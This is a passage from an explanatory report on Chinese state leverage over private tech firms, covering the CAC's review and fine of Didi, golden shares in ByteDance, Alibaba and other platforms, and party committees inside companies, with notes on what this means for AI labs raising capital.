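The first group makes up 86% of the total. One passenger could account for hundreds of inferences about trips, so the total is a poor guide to how many people Didi harmed. The violations involving facial recognition data and unencrypted identity numbers cover far fewer records but are more serious. None of the 16 violations concerns the share sale or sending data abroad. The CAC said it had also found data handling that seriously affected national security, but that the law required it to keep the details secret.

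The fine was about 4.5% of Didi's 2021 revenue, which Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022) put at 178 billion yuan. The Personal Information Protection Law allows at most 5%, as Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) noted. That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began, but the CAC could apply it because, by its account, Didi's violations had started in June 2015 and were still going on. The CAC did not explain how it decided on the amount. Mayer Brown's *The CAC is Coming* (2022) called the fine the largest ever for breaking data protection rules, ahead of the $877 million that Amazon faced in the European Union.

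In January 2023, after an 18-month ban, the review office let Didi register new users again, and the app returned to the stores.

### How a cybersecurity review works

When the CAC opened the Didi case, its 2020 review rules covered purchases of network equipment and services by operators of critical information infrastructure (systems important to national security), and did not mention share sales. DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) explained that such a review should normally end within 45 days. The possible penalties were modest, such as a fine of up to ten times the price of the equipment. The CAC's announcement did not name any purchase by Didi or say that Didi operated critical infrastructure.

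To fill the gap, the CAC published *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised, Draft for Comment)*, translated by Creemers (2021), on July 10, eight days into the review. The final rules took effect in February 2022. They cover data handling by online platforms as well as purchases, and introduced the 1-million-user threshold for reviewing foreign listings. Didi had 493 million annual users, about 500 times the threshold. The CSRC also joined the 12 agencies that had run the earlier system.

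For a firm that wants to list abroad, a review now works as follows, according to the text translated by Creemers and Webster:

1. The firm applies to the review office before it submits listing papers to the foreign exchange. It supplies a declaration, its own analysis of the effects on national security and the documents prepared for the share sale.
2. The office decides whether the listing needs a review and tells the firm in writing.
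3. If it does, the office assesses the risk that someone could steal, leak or illegally export important data. It also considers whether a listing could let a foreign government influence, control or misuse the data.
4. The office sends a proposed conclusion to the other agencies. If they agree, it notifies the firm and the review ends.
5. If they disagree, the special stage begins. The office studies the case again and consults them a second time before it seeks the party commission's approval.

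A review that goes through every step can take nearly seven months, even without extensions. Share prices can change a lot in that time, so a firm cannot plan a sale around a favourable market. During the review, the firm must take whatever measures the review office requires to reduce risk. A firm that thinks its reviewers are biased can complain to that office or another department, but the rules describe no appeal to a court.

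Didi's case took more than a year, including the review and the separate penalty investigation that followed. If the procedure had existed in the spring of 2021, Didi would have learned in advance whether it could list.

### Data security or defiance

The security explanation is based on the data Didi held. The company had a top-level mapping licence and recorded journeys across the country in real time. In 2015 the state news agency Xinhua used Didi data to show which government ministries had the most traffic, and the Ministry of Public Security was among the busiest. A foreign government with similar data could learn when officials were working late or where they went.

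The New York listing was a possible route for such data to leave China. Under a US law of December 2020, foreign companies faced removal from American exchanges if they withheld their auditors' working papers from US regulators for three years. China had long refused to hand those papers over. Chinese officials worried that Didi's disclosures would give foreigners access to its data.

This fear looks exaggerated if it means that American regulators would receive trip records. Auditors check a company's accounts, and Bruce Pang, an analyst at China Renaissance, said a US listing required only some financial disclosure. A Didi vice-president said the company kept all its domestic user data on servers in China. Gatley's version is easier to believe. He thought Chinese regulators did not know where Didi's data was vulnerable and wanted to find out before the company answered to an American regulator.

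The authorities' next steps also fit a concern about foreign access. They opened reviews of two other companies that had just listed in New York, the recruitment platform Boss Zhipin and the truck-booking group Full Truck Alliance. Caixin's account mentions no ignored warning in either case. The 2022 rules apply to listings in a foreign country, a phrase that experts took to exclude Hong Kong, according to China Briefing's *A Close Reading of China’s New Cybersecurity Review Measures*. If the authorities had only wanted to punish companies for raising money outside the mainland, they would have had little reason to exempt Hong Kong.

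But in August 2022, two months after Didi left New York, China agreed to let American inspectors examine the audit papers of its US-listed companies. The authorities evidently thought they could manage the risk for most firms, and may have found the agreement easier to accept once Didi was gone.

The political explanation is that Didi had defied a warning and the authorities wanted to make an example of it. According to the South China Morning Post, officials privately described the listing in July 2021 as *yang feng yin wei* (obeying in public and defying in private), a phrase the party also uses for disloyal officials. A year later the CAC used the phrase in its published statement, and accused Didi of refusing "clear requirements" from regulators and maliciously evading supervision. The evidence of a political motive is stronger here than for Ant, because no official document on Ant's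 suspension mentions Jack Ma's speech. But the CAC did not say that the requirements included postponing the listing, and it may have meant orders about how Didi handled data.

The choice of measures also supports the political explanation. Stopping new registrations limited how much more data Didi could collect, but did nothing to protect data on its 493 million existing users. The measure mainly helped Didi's competitors. The published violations had been going on for six years when the review began, and the CAC had not acted on them before Didi listed.

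Concern about foreign access probably explains the new rules and the pressure on Didi to leave New York, but the harshness of Didi's treatment is hard to explain without its defiance.

No court decided whether the CAC had told Didi to postpone its share sale, because the American lawsuit over the question never reached trial. Shareholders accused Didi of hiding such an instruction, and in March 2024 a federal judge let their case go ahead. Didi identified more than 40,000 relevant documents and sent them to the Chinese authorities for approval before releasing them. It then withheld about 2,100 and described almost every one only as "government information", as the judge recorded in *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation* (Kaplan, 2025). He ordered a fuller description but did not force Didi to release them all. Didi agreed to pay $740 million to settle the case, and the judge approved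 the settlement in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Didi’s $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval* (2026).

### Chinese listings in New York after Didi

Chinese companies had raised more than $15 billion in New York in the first half of 2021, a record pace. Within days of the Didi review, the bike-sharing company Hello postponed its US listing and the audio app Himalaya dropped its own. Himalaya began to consider Hong Kong instead.

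In the same week, the State Council promised new rules on overseas listings and data transfers. One result was the cybersecurity review. The other was a CSRC rule that since March 2023 has required Chinese companies to file with the regulator when they list outside the mainland, whether they sell shares directly or through an offshore parent. This closed the route that Didi had used. A company that lists in Hong Kong avoids the automatic cybersecurity review but still needs the CSRC to accept its filing.

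Large Chinese listings in New York became rare after Didi's. One of the biggest since then, by the electric car maker Zeekr in May 2024, raised about $441 million, a tenth of what Didi raised.

The Didi case was one of several causes. The US audit law had already put Chinese companies at risk of removal from American exchanges, and Chinese technology shares had been falling since February 2021. American investors also had a new reason to demand a discount, because they had lost money on Didi after Chinese regulators intervened two days after they bought its shares. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told the South China Morning Post that Beijing wanted to control how companies listed abroad, not to prevent them from doing so. The procedures that followed fit her reading, but they left companies with more steps to complete and fewer buyers for their shares.

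### What the case cost Didi and where it stands now

Didi's market value fell from about $67.5 billion at its listing to $18.8 billion in March 2024, according to Capital Brief's *Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Global to face US lawsuit*. The loss of $49 billion is about 40 times the fine. Didi's shares still trade in the United States, but only over the counter, directly between dealers. In June 2026 they cost $3.60, according to FinancialContent's *OTC:DIDIY Stock Quote*, which is 74% below the offer price.

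The investigation did not cause all of this. Pandemic restrictions also cut travel in China in 2022, and Didi has since lost money abroad. The direct costs, the fine and the US settlement, are easier to attribute. Together they came to about $1.94 billion, or 44% of what Didi had raised.

Didi's Chinese business recovered. It averaged 40.9 million rides a day in China in the third quarter of 2026, and the daily average had grown for 15 quarters in a row, according to 凤凰网's *滴滴三季度营收增12.2%净利降89%，国际业务亏损扩大拖累利润* (2026). That growth began in early 2023, when the app returned. The prospectus implied about 31 million transactions a day in China, so volume is up by roughly a third. Didi may still have lost market share, because the whole market grew and for 18 months only its rivals could sign up new customers.

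Didi's weak point is now its overseas business. Its adjusted net profit fell 89% in the third quarter, to 142 million yuan, because losses abroad grew to 2.9 billion yuan as it spent heavily on subsidies in Latin America. It also keeps investing in AI for driverless cars. In August 2026 it began testing a new driverless taxi with passengers in parts of Guangzhou and Beijing, according to 第一财经's *新增7成高价值订单正在改变司机收入* (2026). By late November it had spent $1.96 billion buying back shares, according to 凤凰网's *滴滴2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Didi can afford these buybacks, so it is not desperate for capital, but it has no main exchange where it can raise more.

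### What founders with large stores of data could learn

Founders learned that obeying the written rules was not enough. One of the South China Morning Post's sources said the listing complied with every applicable Chinese law, but the authorities punished Didi anyway. A founder who hears an oral "suggestion" from the CAC now has good reason to treat it as an order and get clearance from every agency involved before raising money. The 2022 rules make getting clearance somewhat easier, because a firm can ask for a written answer.

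An offshore parent offers little protection. Reed Smith's *Extraterritorial application of China's law to a non-China entity* (2022) explained that the CAC fined Didi's Cayman Islands company because that company had the final say over how the Chinese businesses handled data. The fines on Cheng and Liu were small relative to their wealth, but they showed that the CAC would hold executives personally responsible. The Manus order later showed that completing a deal before regulators intervene is not a defence either.

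Regulators can also use data violations as grounds to act against a firm that has annoyed them for some other reason. A platform with hundreds of millions of users has probably collected something it should not have, and the CAC can count violations from several years at once. AI companies are also exposed, because people type private and commercial secrets into chatbots, and regulators began asking in 2026 how the companies handle those prompts. A popular chatbot can pass 1 million users within days, so almost any consumer AI company that wants to list in New York would need a cybersecurity review first.

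The Didi case affects investment in AGI mainly by making American public markets much harder for Chinese labs to use. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars has few alternatives that large. It can list in Hong Kong or Shanghai, or raise money from Chinese state funds, large technology companies or its own founder. A lab that sells only to businesses, or has no product at all, would hold far less personal data and give the CAC fewer grounds to intervene, but it would also have less revenue to fund its research.

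## Golden shares in ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms

The CAC had a firmer means of influencing ByteDance than the spoken warning it had used to try to slow Didi's listing. Two months before that listing, an investor with ties to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and put a party official on its board.

This was a golden share, which Chinese documents call a special management share. The holder's power comes from rights written into the company's articles, so the state can acquire that power for very little money.

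### From media reform to a rule for news licences

The party's Central Committee took up the idea of golden shares for media companies in November 2013. Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024) describes the proposal: a government fund would hold a small stake in a large media company, so that the company could take money from private and foreign investors while remaining under state influence. From 2015 the government also used golden shares to keep control of state-owned enterprises while giving up its majority stake, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. By contrast, the state had never owned the private internet firms in which it bought stakes.

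The party-state first tried to introduce golden shares in 2016. On May 18 the press and broadcasting regulator urged the main online video platforms, including Youku and Tencent's video service, to sell between 1% and 10% of their shares to state media groups. It wanted preliminary agreements by June 10 and final contracts by July. The new shareholders would screen programmes in advance and have a say in investments, partnerships and senior appointments, according to Global Voices, a citizen media site. The regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a later Financial Times article republished by the NZ Herald.

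Officials wanted to check online material before publication, as propaganda officials could in traditional media. Websites mostly deleted material afterwards, on instruction. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, told a state newspaper that the government could not punish sites daily or close them at will without provoking a backlash. The July deadline seems to have had little effect on the largest platforms. The known state stake in a Youku company dates from September 2022, and the one in a Tencent company from October 2023.

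In May 2017 the CAC wrote golden shares into its rules for online news. Article 6, translated in DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), requires news services "meeting conditions" to adopt a special management share system. It leaves the details to separate CAC rules and doesn't specify a minimum stake or any rights. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the rules on internet publishing contained a similar clause.

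The 2017 rules define news broadly to include reporting and comment on politics, the economy, foreign affairs and sudden events, whether on a website, microblog, messaging tool or live stream. A platform that carries such material needs a three-year licence. The fine for operating without one is at most 30,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large company. But a licensee that stops meeting the conditions may have to suspend its news updates, and the CAC will not renew its licence. A large platform therefore has a strong reason to accept a golden share if the CAC asks for one.

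### ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary

In April 2021 WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the ByteDance subsidiary that holds the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. The investor's three owners are a company connected to the CAC, a Beijing cultural investment group and China Media Group Mobile, according to Chinascope. In 2022 ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service to reduce confusion between the Chinese business and the offshore parent, a person with knowledge of the discussions told The Information.

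According to a Reuters report cited in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, the parties agreed on the stake in late 2019 but only registered it in 2021. If so, the agreement came before both the platform crackdown and the Trump administration's attempt in 2020 to force a sale of TikTok's American business. That would contradict some media reports, repeated by Sayari, that explained the purchase as a response to the attempted sale.

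The investor could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang. He had headed the CAC division that supervised online commentary, and had visited companies to lead study sessions on the party and Xi. Wu's background in censorship fits what Curtis Milhaupt, a corporate governance specialist at Stanford Law School, called the "ideological component" that distinguishes China's state sector from other countries' large state sectors.

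The Financial Times saw the subsidiary's charter, which gives Wu these rights:

- He has a say in business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits.
- He votes on the appointment and pay of the three top executives.
- The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief.
- He can chair a content safety committee or choose its chair.
- He can call a board meeting whenever he wants one.

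Wu's right to approve the editor-in-chief matters most for censorship, because the 2017 rules make the editor-in-chief responsible for all news content. The Financial Times wrote that Wu could appoint the editor-in-chief, but the clause it quoted only requires his approval. He can keep rejecting candidates, but he cannot install someone the company has not proposed. When Wu joined the board, the editor-in-chief was Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of ByteDance's party committee, so the party already had someone it trusted in the post.

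### Alibaba's Guangzhou Lujiao unit

The Alibaba deal followed the same pattern, but much less is known about the rights that came with it. The investor was WangTouSuiCheng (Beijing) Technology, which belongs entirely to the China Internet Investment Fund. The CAC and the finance ministry set up that fund. On January 4, 2023 WangTouSuiCheng took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary, according to registry data cited by BNN Bloomberg (2023). (Business Today (2023), also citing registration records, put the purchase in December.)

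A new director, Zhou Mo, joined the subsidiary's board the same day. The director is probably the mid-level CAC official of the same name, but neither Alibaba nor the CAC responded when the Financial Times asked about the deal.

Two people involved told the newspaper that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Youku, Alibaba's video service, and UCWeb, its browser. Guangzhou Lujiao's registered business is "research and experimentation", so the registry entry alone would not have revealed that purpose. The subsidiary's charter is not public, so it is unclear whether Zhou has the same powers as Wu or only an ordinary director's vote.

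Alibaba already had a state shareholder in its video business. In September 2022, a vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought 1% of Youku's film and television unit, and Jin Jun, who managed one of the group's subsidiaries, joined the board. Entertainment and culture brought in only about 4% of Alibaba's revenue, according to Global Finance. Officials evidently chose these units for what they published, because if they had wanted a hold on Alibaba's profits, they would have started with its shopping sites.

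### Weibo, Kuaishou and Tencent

The clearest official description of a golden share is in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Weibo, a social network similar to X. Most information on the short-video company Kuaishou comes from registry records, including the price reported by Shen in the South China Morning Post and the date in The Standard's *State buys into Douyin Kuaishou*. Kuaishou gave its own version in Reuters' *China’s Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business*. For Tencent, the Reuters reporter Ye relied on the corporate database Qichacha.

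| Firm | Registry records and company filings | Press reports, denials and inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo | In April 2020 WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology paid 10.7 million yuan for 1% of Beijing Weimeng Technology. It can appoint one of three directors and veto some content decisions and some future financings. | Sayari found that a director of the investor shares a name with a CAC official. |
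| Kuaishou | In October 2022 Beijing Radio and Television Station paid 1.01 million yuan for 1% of Beijing Kuaishou Technology. A new director, Shi Yesen, joined at about the same time. | Rumours gave the broadcaster a veto, which Kuaishou denied. Shi shares a name with a former executive of one of the broadcaster's subsidiaries. |
| Tencent | In October 2023 Wangtou Zhicheng, owned by the China Internet Investment Fund, paid 600,000 yuan for 1% of Shenzhen Yayue Technology. | No report describes the rights. Tencent declined to comment. |

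Weibo's description deserves the most weight, because the company also filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and could face legal action if it misled investors. Holders of golden shares in other firms may not have the same rights. Such stakes only "sometimes" bring a board seat, according to a longer version of the Tencent story in ThePrint, and von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, called the details "often murky".

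Firms seem to have had some room to bargain over who bought the shares. In January 2023 a person close to Tencent said the company was pushing for the buyer to be a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the CAC's fund. Bilibili, a video site, wanted one from Shanghai. A local government may be easier to deal with, since it also wants jobs and taxes from the firm. Kuaishou's shareholder belongs to the Beijing city government, but Tencent ended up with the CAC's fund.

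The four stakes with known prices, in subsidiaries of ByteDance, Weibo, Kuaishou and Tencent, cost 14.3 million yuan in total, about $2 million. The price of the stake in Weimeng, one of Weibo's VIEs, implies that the whole company was worth about $150 million. Yet Weimeng and Weibo's other VIE together brought in about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025. One reason for the low price is that Weimeng passes substantially all its economic benefits to a Weibo subsidiary under service contracts. This leaves little profit for shareholders, so the state investor is unlikely to have bought the stake for its dividends.

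Unlike ordinary state investment, golden shares bring a firm almost no capital. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes the growing role of state investment in technology start-ups, and a state AI fund has taken a voting stake in DeepSeek.

### How a 1% shareholder can block a decision

Suppose that a company has 100 shares, each with one vote, and the state owns one. It will lose any vote in which the other shareholders stand together. The ByteDance charter gives the state powers that do not depend on this count:

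| Decision | With 1% of the votes and no special rights | Under the ByteDance charter |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, investment plans and mergers | 1 vote in 100 | 1 vote in 3 on the board, where the other two directors can outvote Wu on some issues |
| Appointing or dismissing the editor-in-chief | 1 vote in 100 | The company cannot act without Wu's approval |
| Running the content safety committee | No special role | Wu chairs it or chooses the chair |
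| Calling a board meeting | Too few votes to insist | Wu can call one at any time |

The board seat alone raises the state's share of the votes from 1% to 33%, but the other two directors could still outvote Wu where the charter allows it. His approval right over the editor-in-chief is much stronger because no majority can override it. However, he can only use it to block an appointment, not to make the company launch a product or spend money.

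The VIE structure makes the state's position more secure. Four employees of Weibo or its parent own the other 99% of Weimeng and have signed the usual VIE contracts. The state investor has not, so Weibo cannot vote the state's shares or force it to sell. If a Chinese court or regulator struck down the contracts, Weibo's foreign investors could lose their claim on Weimeng, but the state would keep its 1%.

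### Whether golden shares give the state command of a firm

In March 2023 the US congressman Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Chinese Communist Party controlled the app. Chew said no. Crenshaw replied that the Chinese government held golden shares in TikTok's parent, ByteDance, as The Wire China recounted. He implied that these shares let the party-state direct the whole company. The exiled economist He Qinglian had similarly predicted in 2016 that such stakes would amount to nationalising private firms in strategic industries.

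Zhang was more measured, telling Global Finance that the investments in Weibo and ByteDance had given the government board seats, vetoes and influence over content.

TikTok said in *Myth vs. Fact*, a document prepared for American lawmakers, that a state-affiliated entity owned 1% of ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary because Chinese law requires media licences for certain news and information products. It added that the stake had no bearing on business outside China and that none of ByteDance's five directors belonged to any government. ByteDance told the Financial Times that the subsidiary had no "ownership, visibility or input" in its global operations.

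ByteDance is right, and Crenshaw was wrong, about where the stake is. A company structure chart described by Fortune (2023) shows that the 1% stake is in the Chinese subsidiary, which the offshore parent controls by contract. A director of the subsidiary has no vote on the parent's board. The link to licences is also plausible, since the 2017 rules tie golden shares to online news.

But ByteDance's explanation does not account for Wu's say in mergers, profits and executives' pay, which a regulator does not need in order to check a news feed. Weibo's state investor can also veto some financings as well as content decisions. The ByteDance subsidiary is important to the group. Douyin is the group's main source of profit, and the subsidiary holds licences to some of ByteDance's core technology in China, according to a summary by Legis1 of a 2026 analysis from the US Congressional Research Service.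 ByteDance also still owns the algorithm behind TikTok and licenses a copy to the new American-controlled joint venture, so its Chinese and foreign operations can share technology even if they have separate boards. This casts doubt on whether the separation is complete, but it does not show that Wu has influenced TikTok.

ThePrint's version of the Reuters story went further, describing golden shares as a way for the government to gain access to online data and monitor firms' business. The monitoring is plausible because directors see plans and accounts, but none of the charter rights that the Financial Times listed concerns access to users' data.

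The CAC still summoned ByteDance's and Alibaba's platforms over their content in September 2025, after it had acquired these stakes. It would have had little need to do so if its directors could dictate what the platforms published. The CAC may also have wanted to make a public example of the companies, so the summonses do not prove that the directors have little influence, but they do show that the CAC still relies on its ordinary regulatory powers.

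Under those ordinary powers, an agency can have an app removed from every store, as it did with Didi's, so it does not need a 1% stake to make a company obey. A golden share mainly gives the state earlier information and a chance to object before a decision becomes public. For most corporate decisions this looks like influence rather than command, but it comes close to control over senior editorial appointments at ByteDance. A student brief published by GW Law describes the government as using golden shares to exert control, "or at least the option of it". Without board minutes, outsiders cannot tell how often Wu or the other directors have used that option.

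The same brief described a shift from fines to ownership stakes, but some of the stakes came months before the first large fines. Weibo sold a golden share in April 2020, and ByteDance had reportedly agreed to sell one by then. The purchases continued at Alibaba and Tencent in 2023, as the fines eased. The easing of fines is therefore weak evidence for the bending claim.

### Golden shares and the companies that develop AI

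A golden share gives the state rights in a single company within a group, so its relevance to AI depends on whether that company trains the group's models, owns them or offers them to the public. A different company may do each of these. None of the five firms' known golden shares is in a company whose main business is AI.

ByteDance is the most likely exception in practice, because the subsidiary with the state director, Wu, is its main operating company in China and has rights to important technology. Wu has a say in the investment plans behind AI models if that subsidiary develops or pays for them, but he has no formal vote if a sister company does the work. It is unclear whether his powers over content cover a chatbot's answers. The state investor acquired those powers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Financial Times described them as covering media platforms such as Douyin and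 Toutiao.

The evidence for the other firms is weaker. Guangzhou Lujiao's "research and experimentation" could describe an AI laboratory, but the people who explained the deal mentioned only video and browsing. Tencent's Shenzhen Yayue is registered as an information technology and internet services business, which could cover almost anything.

Weibo's structure shows how a firm might keep large investments away from a state director. Weimeng holds Weibo's internet licences and has the state shareholder. A separate company, Weimeng Chuangke, holds Weibo's investments and belongs entirely to two employees. A group could likewise put its AI researchers and data centres in a company without a golden share. Officials could then ask for a stake in that company too, and Sayari thought they might extend golden shares beyond media. They could cite the 2017 rules if the company's chatbot supplied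 news or comment on public affairs. Even without a new stake, a licensed news platform must report any new function that could shape public opinion and undergo a security assessment.

On their own, golden shares are a weak reason to avoid spending heavily on AGI. They give the state about 1% of a subsidiary and usually a minority of board votes at most, and they leave the founders' shares in the parent untouched. They might reduce one risk, since a firm with a CAC official on its board is less likely than Didi to misjudge what the regulator wants. Investors should worry most about the veto over financings. At Weibo, it covers only some fundraising by Weimeng, which has little need of new capital. In an AI lab that had to raise billions of dollars every year, the same clause could let the state decide who could fund the next data centre.

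## Party committees inside private technology firms

ByteDance already had a party committee when the state bought its golden share in 2021. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and nearly all of China's other largest private firms also have one. A party committee influences a firm through the posts its members hold there and the party's authority over those members. The committee itself owns no shares and has no vote on the board.

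### The rules on forming a unit

Article 30 of the party's 2022 constitution, which China Daily (2023) published in English, requires a party unit in every enterprise with at least three full party members. The unit may be a branch, a general branch or a committee, depending on the number of members, and a committee can have many branches under it. Members elect its leaders for three to five years, but a higher party body must approve the choice of secretary.

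Article 18 of the revised *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires companies to provide "necessary conditions" for party activities. The revision took effect in July 2024, but company law has provided for party units since 1994. The US-China Business Council's *Communist Party Groups in Foreign Companies in China* noted that the law also covers foreign-invested companies and does not specify what the units should do. Firms pay the units' running costs out of their management expenses.

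In September 2020, seven weeks before the Shanghai exchange halted Ant's share sale, the General Office of the CCP Central Committee issued its *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*. United front work is the party's effort to win over influential people outside its own ranks, so the document deals mainly with owners and senior managers. It calls for stronger party units in private firms and for a group of business people who are "reliable and useful at critical moments". Officials must consult the party unit in an entrepreneur's firm before giving the entrepreneur a political post, such as a seat in a legislature, which gives the unit a little leverage over owners who want such posts.

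The opinion's most contested line calls for officials to guide private firms towards "a modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics", a phrase it doesn't define. In state-owned firms the phrase means a system built around party leadership, so foreign observers had reason to be alarmed. *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, took the timing as a sign of confidence, because the United States was then scrutinising Huawei's and TikTok's links to the Chinese government. But the opinion gives party units no vote or veto over business decisions, and it includes promises to consult entrepreneurs and protect their property.

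### Private and state-owned firms compared

A party unit has far more formal power in a state-owned firm than in a private one. The table is based on Article 33 of the party constitution, Articles 18 and 170 of the Company Law, and usual practice.

| | Private firm | State-owned firm |
|---|---|---|
| Role under the party constitution | Oversees the firm's compliance with the law, leads its trade union and promotes its healthy development | Leads the firm and decides major issues |
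| Role under the Company Law | Not specified | Plays a leading role and discusses major business matters |
| Relation to the board | No formal place in its decisions | Considers major issues before the board votes |
| Party secretary | An employee elected by the members, often a senior manager | Normally also the chairman of the board |

The provision on state firms wrote an existing practice into law. *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng, 2026) describes the revised Company Law as the first to give party branches formal leadership and major decision-making authority in state-owned enterprises.

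The stricter rules apply only to companies that the state owns or controls, so a 1% golden share does not bring a firm under them. An AI lab that sold a controlling stake to the state would have to give its party unit a leading role, even if its founders had agreed otherwise with the state.

### How many firms have a unit

Most of the coverage figures below come from MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020), which drew on surveys by the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the party-led body for private business. The 73.1% figure comes from the party's Organization Department, as cited in CSIS's *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*.

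| Year | Share with a party unit | What was counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 35.6% | Private firms in the federation's survey |
| 2018 | 48.3% | 3,973 private firms in the same survey |
| 2018 | 73.1% | Private companies, as reported by the Organization Department |
| 2019 | 92.4% | The 500 largest private firms by revenue |
| 2019 | 12% | Foreign-invested firms in Hangzhou |

In the survey, the share of private firms with party units stayed at about 35% for a decade, then rose steadily under Xi. CSIS explained that officials only lightly enforced the requirement to form these units until 2012, when the party issued twenty provisions for strengthening them.

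Neither national percentage for 2018 can describe every private firm. China had 15.6 million private firms that year, so 48.3% would be about 7.5 million firms and 73.1% about 11.4 million. Yet the party had only 5.43 million primary-level organisations in total at the end of 2025, including those in villages and government departments, according to eHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026). Small firms in a business park can share one unit, which explains part of the gap. Both percentages probably also leave out many of the smallest firms.

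*Private Enterprise Under Xiconomics*, a commentary from CHOICE, a network of China researchers in Europe, cited official figures of 1.6 million party cells in private companies in 2023. This figure counts cells rather than firms, and a single large company can have dozens. It may also include cells in state-owned firms.

Firm size explains much of the variation in coverage. Among firms without a unit, 84% told the federation they employed too few party members. Coverage was 61.7% in manufacturing but 26.2% in wholesale and retail, where firms tend to be smaller. It was also higher in the north-west (58.7%) than in the south (31.5%).

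### Units at the large technology firms

NetEase, a games and internet company, has one of the better documented committees. In 2023, about 30,000 people worked at the company, including 1,331 party members organised in 22 branches. The party secretary was one of its twelve vice-presidents. The other committee members came from senior management and usually included the head of human resources and the editor-in-chief of the company's publications. Neither the chief executive nor any director sat on the committee. A NetEase manager told visiting researchers that the committee had no influence on commercial decisions.

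The committee had more influence over content. During the party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a team guided by the committee checked NetEase's news pages and advertisements against the party's line and made more than 200 suggestions. Managers could accept this as ordinary risk control, since regulators would have punished the company for a serious mistake during a congress.

ByteDance's committee was similarly connected to content, since its secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also the company's editor-in-chief. In April 2018 regulators closed the company's joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized and promised to strengthen party work among the staff and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. He was offering the party a larger role in the company, hoping to keep his other apps open.

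Guo Kaitian, a senior vice-president at Tencent, was the company's party secretary during the crackdown. Shao Xiaofeng, a former police officer who also held a senior post at Alibaba, was party secretary there for some years. In 2018 the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, revealed that Jack Ma was a party member, but his membership did not protect him or Ant two years later. Much less is known about Baidu's committee. None of the four companies publishes minutes of its committee meetings, so outsiders know who some of the leaders are but not what they discuss or whether managers follow their advice.

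Even less is known about the newer AI labs, and there is no reliable public information on whether DeepSeek or Moonshot AI has a party unit, or what such a unit does. But a firm needs so few party members to form a unit that most sizeable labs probably have one. At NetEase's ratio of members to staff, a lab of 150 people would have six or seven members, about twice the three needed. Labs that recruit from leading Chinese universities may well have more.

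Going public can add obligations. MacroPolo noted that Beijing had made party units mandatory for listed companies. By 2022 almost half of the private companies listed on the mainland had also written the party into their charters, up from 5% in 2018. About four in five of those used the standard wording of the Company Law, and the rest gave the party a larger role. NetEase, which is listed in New York and Hong Kong, said in its 2022 annual report that neither its charter nor those of its operating companies had such a provision. An AI lab that lists in Hong Kong instead of Shanghai can probably avoid changing its charter, but it would still need a party unit if at least three of its employees in China were full party members.

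### What a unit does

Much of a party unit's work is routine. It recruits members, collects dues, runs study sessions on Xi's speeches and party history, and may organise charity work. It also gives local officials a contact inside the firm and managers early news of policy.

Party committees' influence on management varies between firms. CVTE, an electronics maker in Guangzhou with about 6,000 employees, had about 1,700 party members on staff in 2023. Its party secretary was also the executive in charge of strategic resources, and other committee members ran human resources and risk control. At Lion TCR, a biotechnology firm based in Singapore with about 60 employees in Guangzhou, the chief executive called the party committee's function mainly "symbolic". Lion set up the committee at officials' request, and a local government fund later invested in the company.

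CVTE chose its party committee members so that each one's party role matched their management role, which makes it hard to tell who is influencing whom. When a head of human resources who also handles party membership promotes a party member, the party may have gained an ally in management, or the company may simply have promoted a good manager. Of listed private companies, 58.4% have at least one member of the party organisation on the board, the supervisory board or the management team.

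Formal power over staffing would be a larger step. The Nation's *What's Left of Communism in China?* described guidelines under which private companies should accept the party's decision-making power over human resources, but said it was too early to know what form this would take. A similar phrase in the 2020 opinion concerns choosing business people for public roles and does not mention hiring inside firms.

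### Studies of investment, jobs and innovation

Firms with party units tend to be larger than those without, and their owners may have better political connections, so a simple comparison can mislead. One analysis of a 2012 survey of Chinese private firms tried to correct for this by matching similar firms, among other methods. Firms with a unit had a 3.2% higher operating rate (roughly the share of capacity in use), and their owners were 4.5% more willing to seize opportunities and expand quickly. Both effects are small, and matching cannot remove differences that the survey did not record. For example, a well-connected owner might have both a party unit and more orders.

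The three-member rule offers another way around the problem, because a firm with three party members should differ little from a firm with two. *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance* (2022) made this comparison using a 2006 national survey. The method works only for firms close to the threshold, so it cannot measure a committee's effect in a company with thousands of party members.

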